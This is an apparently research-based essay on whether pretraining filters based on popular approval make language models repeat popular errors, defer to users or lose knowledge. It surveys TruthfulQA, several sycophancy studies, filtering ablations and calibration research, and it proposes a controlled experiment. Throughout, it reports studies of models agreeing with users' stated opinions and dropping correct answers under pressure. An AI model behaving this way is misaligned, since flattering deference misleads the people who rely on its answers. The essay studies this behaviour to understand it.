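Keep rates and bit counts describe only the training text, so showing that a model depends on lay opinion also requires examining its answers. A base model with this dependence might repeat popular errors, agree with whatever view the reader has stated, or lack knowledge that lay readers don't value. Each of these faults could have other causes, so finding one in a base model doesn't show that a filter caused it.

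### Popular errors

A model can give a false answer because it learned too little from its training text or because it learned false claims that the text contains. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an example of each from GPT-3. The model got 14,812 when it multiplied 1,241 by 123 because it had not learned enough about multiplication. Its answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck probably repeated what people write. The paper calls the second kind of answer an *imitative falsehood*, meaning a false answer that is likely given the model's training text.

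TruthfulQA contains 817 questions written to provoke false answers that models learn by imitating human text. Of these, 437 come from a batch that was tested on GPT-3 to remove questions it consistently got right. The other 380 were written without testing. The most truthful model, the largest GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access did so on 94%. "I don't know" counts as truthful, so a better comparison may be the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was 21% for GPT-3 and 87% for the person.

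Larger models were generally less truthful. In the open GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Imitation would explain this, because a larger model reproduces its training text more closely. Selecting questions that GPT-3 had failed may also have contributed. But larger models did better on questions that had the same syntax and involved no misconception, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the trend.

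These results are weak evidence about the effects of filtering. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had upvoted and GPT-3 partly on pages that resembled them, but the models differ in size and in much else about their training text. The mirror superstition was also on the web before any filtering, so models could have learned it from unfiltered text.

Suppose 600 web pages say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and 400 say that it doesn't. A model that follows the majority gets this wrong even when trained on all 1,000 pages. If a filter keeps 10% of the mistaken pages and 13% of the correct ones, 60 mistaken pages and 52 correct ones remain. The model still gives the wrong answer, although the filter kept a larger share of the correct pages. To attribute an error to a filter, one has to show that the model would have answered correctly without it.

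*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that pretraining would produce some errors even if every training document were correct. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing else in the text would help it guess them.

A filter can add to these errors without favoring falsehoods. Suppose a fact appears on five web pages and a filter keeps 10% of pages regardless of whether they are true. There is a 59% chance that none of the five survives and a 33% chance that only one does, so a well-documented fact would usually become rare or missing in the training data. A larger crawl might restore the fact, but a developer who saw only the model's wrong answer could easily mistake the loss for a bias toward popular belief.

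A base model can also learn a correction but fail to use it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed base models a list of claims labeled true or false. Each claim was obviously true or obviously false, like the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model could match the labels by judging either what is true or what sounds true, and its answers about the new claims showed which it was doing.

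In the test, checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) from two open families, Olmo 3 and Apertus, switched between truth and plausibility throughout pretraining. In a related test, the examples were sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, so a model could continue the count instead of adding. The largest Olmo 3 got 81% of the new sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Larger models avoided such shortcuts more often, but not reliably.

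Each model was trained on one randomly shuffled corpus, so the filter was the same at every checkpoint. Someone comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model could therefore mistake a chance swing in behaviour for an effect of the filter. The swings may still depend on the text. When the experimenters continued training on text chosen to encourage either real arithmetic or counting, the model settled into whichever behaviour the text encouraged.

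### Siding with the reader

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models agreed with users' stated opinions even before any feedback training. In one prompt, a user called Alice says she is a language researcher and that recent work in her field has been remarkable, then asks whether the model agrees or disagrees that most of it is on the wrong track. Larger models sided with the user more, and the amount of feedback training made little difference. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn to agree with users from conversations between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit.

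The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, repeated the test on opinions about language research with OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The base models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% is neutral, and larger base models did so no more often than smaller ones. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did take the user's side.

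Readers of the post proposed several differences in design that might explain the conflict:

- **Wording.** Perez and colleagues had begun the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is". Adding this phrase raised davinci's figure to 56.7% but lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%.
- **Scoring.** nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the user's answer. Counting how often that answer was the more probable one gave very similar results.
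- **Earlier training.** Anthropic's starting model might already have learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez replied that it had not.

The remaining difference is that the two companies trained different models on different text. One reader argued that a base model's agreeableness depends heavily on its training text and on the prompt. Even if that is right, this comparison can't show which text made the difference.

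Anthropic's result also holds for other models. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that agreement with users' opinions rose with size in Google's PaLM models, and rose again with instruction tuning. Newer base models also tend to agree with the user. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families on questions from Perez's test at each stage of training and measured the percentage of answers that matched the user's view.

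| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Olmo 3's largest rise came in its last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check and involves no human approval. The base figures may be higher than nostalgebraist's partly because Yang and colleagues also asked about politics and philosophy and left out answers that took no clear side.

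Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement between studies. They measure a model's *gap*, the logarithm of how many times more probable it finds its own answer than the one somebody suggests. The *push* is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \ln \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

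The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, the gap is 1.1, and a push of 1.5 changes its answer. If later training changes those figures to 95% and 1%, the gap becomes 4.6, and the same push no longer changes the answer. The finished model looks more independent because it assigns its own answer a higher probability, but the suggestion still pushes it just as much.

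Much of a base model's shift toward a suggested answer comes from the answer being mentioned, rather than from deference to the speaker. Writing "One of the listed options is B" produced between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer is B. Base models do defer mildly, and partly according to the speaker's expertise. When the suggestion came from a professor or the user, the odds of the suggested answer were only about 2.7 times higher than with a mention alone, and a stranger known to be usually wrong added almost nothing.

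In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that later training largely creates the problem. They inserted seven kinds of misleading cue into multiple-choice questions and counted how often models abandoned a correct answer for the one the cue suggested. The Llama 3.1 base model did so 11 times, and its finished version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed a similar contrast. Because these are raw counts, they would be lower for a base model that answered fewer questions correctly to begin with.

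The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model gave way 5,580 times, more often than the finished version. Its developers had used chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Raters' preferences could reach a base model indirectly through such chat models. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible contributing cause but could not test it.

Huang and Cai (2026) come closer to separating the causes in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, because they followed 30 open models through 741 checkpoints. They supplied the model's first verdict on a moral question, had a user contradict it, and measured how much more often the model switched than after a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, the difference was 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage and rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data was added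 to the mixture. Olmo 3's developers had already used their quality classifier to choose web pages for the first stage, so the filter alone did not produce the larger effect.

Instruction data don't always make a model yield to the user. Apertus's pretraining text includes some instruction-style sources, but the 8B model yielded little until supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint. Most of the models began yielding before the later stages of training, but a base model's behaviour predicted little about which questions the finished model would yield on.

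Yang and colleagues also looked for flattery in the training text. In each finished model, they found a pattern of activity associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly different texts produced it. Ordinary pretraining text scored far below the fine-tuning and preference data, and almost none of it reached the highest range. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, also scored below the fine-tuning and preference data for all three model families. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn to flatter from text that Reddit users approve of. But they scored only the assistant's side of the chat data, so the difference may partly reflect the chat format. They also didn't compare web pages that a filter kept with pages it dropped.

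The formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that later training can build on whatever deference a base model starts with. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 models and found that training on human preferences and similar methods made models give way more under repeated pressure.

### Knowledge that filters discard

The clearest way to test whether filtering causes a model to lose knowledge is to train the same model with and without the filter. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They filtered C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, at several levels of strictness with a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM models. The classifier's reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.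 After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model in the same way to answer questions. The table shows the percentage change in performance compared with a model trained on the unfiltered text.

| Text kept | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Common sense | Questions about books | Average over all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 91% | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | −2.2 | +2.5 |
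| Best-scoring 84% | +3.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| Best-scoring 73% | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Best-scoring 46% | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −6.7 | +0.7 |
| Worst-scoring 73% | −2.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 | +2.1 | −3.1 |

Biomedical and academic questions gained the most from the mildest filter, even though the classifier gives low scores to medical papers, other academic text and code. Biomedical questions still gained a little from the strictest filter. Questions about books got worse, although the classifier scores books highly. The sudden fall from +6.4 to −0.3 on academic questions suggests that chance differences between training runs are large. Many of the tests supply a passage to read, so they measure reading comprehension as well as stored knowledge.

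Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for toxicity, using a tool trained on people's ratings of insults, threats and obscenity in online comments. These ratings are closer to lay evaluation than a reference set of Wikipedia and books is, though they record disapproval. Removing the most toxic 24% of the text lowered average performance by 2.0%. Removing the 27% with the lowest quality scores raised it by 1.2%, so having less text can't explain the loss. Some of the text that people find offensive is apparently useful for training, and the models trained on the cleaned text also became worse at recognising toxic language.

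In a further experiment, the researchers removed whole sources from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, papers and other material. A model trained without the medical papers did 5.8% worse on biomedical questions. Removing the academic papers improved performance on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing the web pages from Common Crawl reduced it by 5.9%. The web evidently supplied much of the academic knowledge tested. A developer who filters the web strictly can't assume that a separate collection of papers will make up for the lost knowledge.

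Code is another subject that quality filters may under-select. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* compares DCLM's filter, which was trained partly on popular Reddit answers, with a method that selects pages for variety. It evaluates the resulting models on code in bits per byte, the average information a model still needs to identify each byte of a program, so lower is better. The models had 1.1 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens.

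| How the web text was chosen | Code, web text only | Code, with 30% code added | Language tests, web text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.73 | 0.645 | 47.7% |
| DCLM's filter, top 40% | 2.67 | 0.637 | 50.2% |
| For variety, 40% | 2.56 | 0.625 | 48.9% |

The paper's figures support a milder claim than its description of the filter as causing a collapse in diversity that leaves out code. The filtered text was better for learning code than a random sample of the same web, but worse than the text selected by the variety method. Adding real code narrowed the gap between the filter and the variety method without closing it. On one of the paper's measures of variety, the filtered text scored 179, compared with 168 for the random sample and 204 for the variety method.

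The experiments on web text give little support to the general claim that approval filters deprive models of technical knowledge. Filtering by approval can still do harm, however. Models trained on starred GitHub projects wrote worse programs than models trained on all the code.

### Confidence before and after feedback training

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Pretraining encourages something similar. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the relevant texts continue with answer A, and the model gives A the probability $p$. Its average error in predicting those texts is

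$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The model does best by being as unsure as its text gives it reason to be. Feedback training has no such incentive unless its developers add one, and it can push a preferred answer close to certainty.

Yao and colleagues cite research from 2022 to 2025 showing that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training makes them less so. Their own measurements agree. Later training widened the gap between a model's top two answers by a factor of two to twenty, and the finished models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning contributed to the change, so feedback wasn't the only cause. Accuracy moved by only a few points on three of the four question sets, but by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA.

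There is evidence that base models contain information about their own reliability that later training obscures. To check popular opinion, a developer might do better to use the base model's probabilities than the assistant's confident reply.

But calibration is an average, so a well-calibrated model can still depend on lay opinion. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions. It gets 765 right out of the 900 on which the public is right, and 35 right out of the 100 on which the public is wrong. It is perfectly calibrated overall, with 80% of its answers right, but it is wrong on nearly two thirds of the questions where an independent opinion would be most useful. A filter can cause this by changing $q$. If it removes most of the corrections to a popular error, the model will become confident in that error while still predicting its training text equally well.

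Another argument for independence comes from experiments in which a model outperforms its teacher. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned large models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, to simulate people supervising a system that knows more than they do. The large models were often more accurate than those labels. Burns and colleagues warned that this might be easier than the real problem because the pretraining text already contained examples of people doing the same tasks well, which they called *pretraining leakage*. Fine-tuning may only have drawn out what the large models had already learned, and knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to draw out.

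The leak of pretraining knowledge is partly good news about lay influence, because a base model can have learned chemistry from chemists' writing, and a weaker teacher doesn't necessarily erase what it learned. But the leaked knowledge still comes from selected human writing, so the experiments don't show that it is free of the selectors' preferences. Later attempts to draw out a base model's knowledge without human labels worked well on TruthfulQA but not on political claims.

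The computer-checked proofs that AI models produced in 2026 show that such models can know more than laypeople do. But the proofs don't establish that this knowledge comes from pretraining, because the models also go through extensive later training.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies cited here compares matched models, with and without an approval filter, on questions that divide laypeople and experts. Longpre and colleagues matched their models but used general tests. Lin and colleagues wrote questions about popular misconceptions but compared models that differed in many ways. Their questions also don't quite separate laypeople from experts, since a person with internet access and about two minutes per question avoided nearly all the errors.

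An experiment to test what approval-based selection leaves in a model could train three models of the same size on the same number of tokens, all drawn from one pool of web text. The first would get a random sample, the second would get pages chosen by a classifier trained on popular answers, and the third would get pages chosen by a classifier trained on answers that specialists had approved. Both classifiers would keep the same share of pages, so the third model would help separate the effect of lay taste from the effect of any strict filter. The pool would need to be large enough that no model trained on the same text twice.

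The researchers would also need to survey laypeople and experts to find questions that most laypeople get wrong, and questions on the same subjects that both groups agree on. If the filter makes a model depend on lay opinion, the model should lose accuracy mainly on the questions laypeople get wrong, and its wrong answers should be the popular ones. A loss on both sets would suggest that the filter had removed too much text about the subject.

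Such a test would need roughly 400 contested questions to detect a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% by the usual statistical standards, if the two models' answers are treated as independent samples. The researchers should also test the models before any instruction data enter the mixture, and average over many checkpoints because Olmo 3 switched so suddenly between truth and plausibility.
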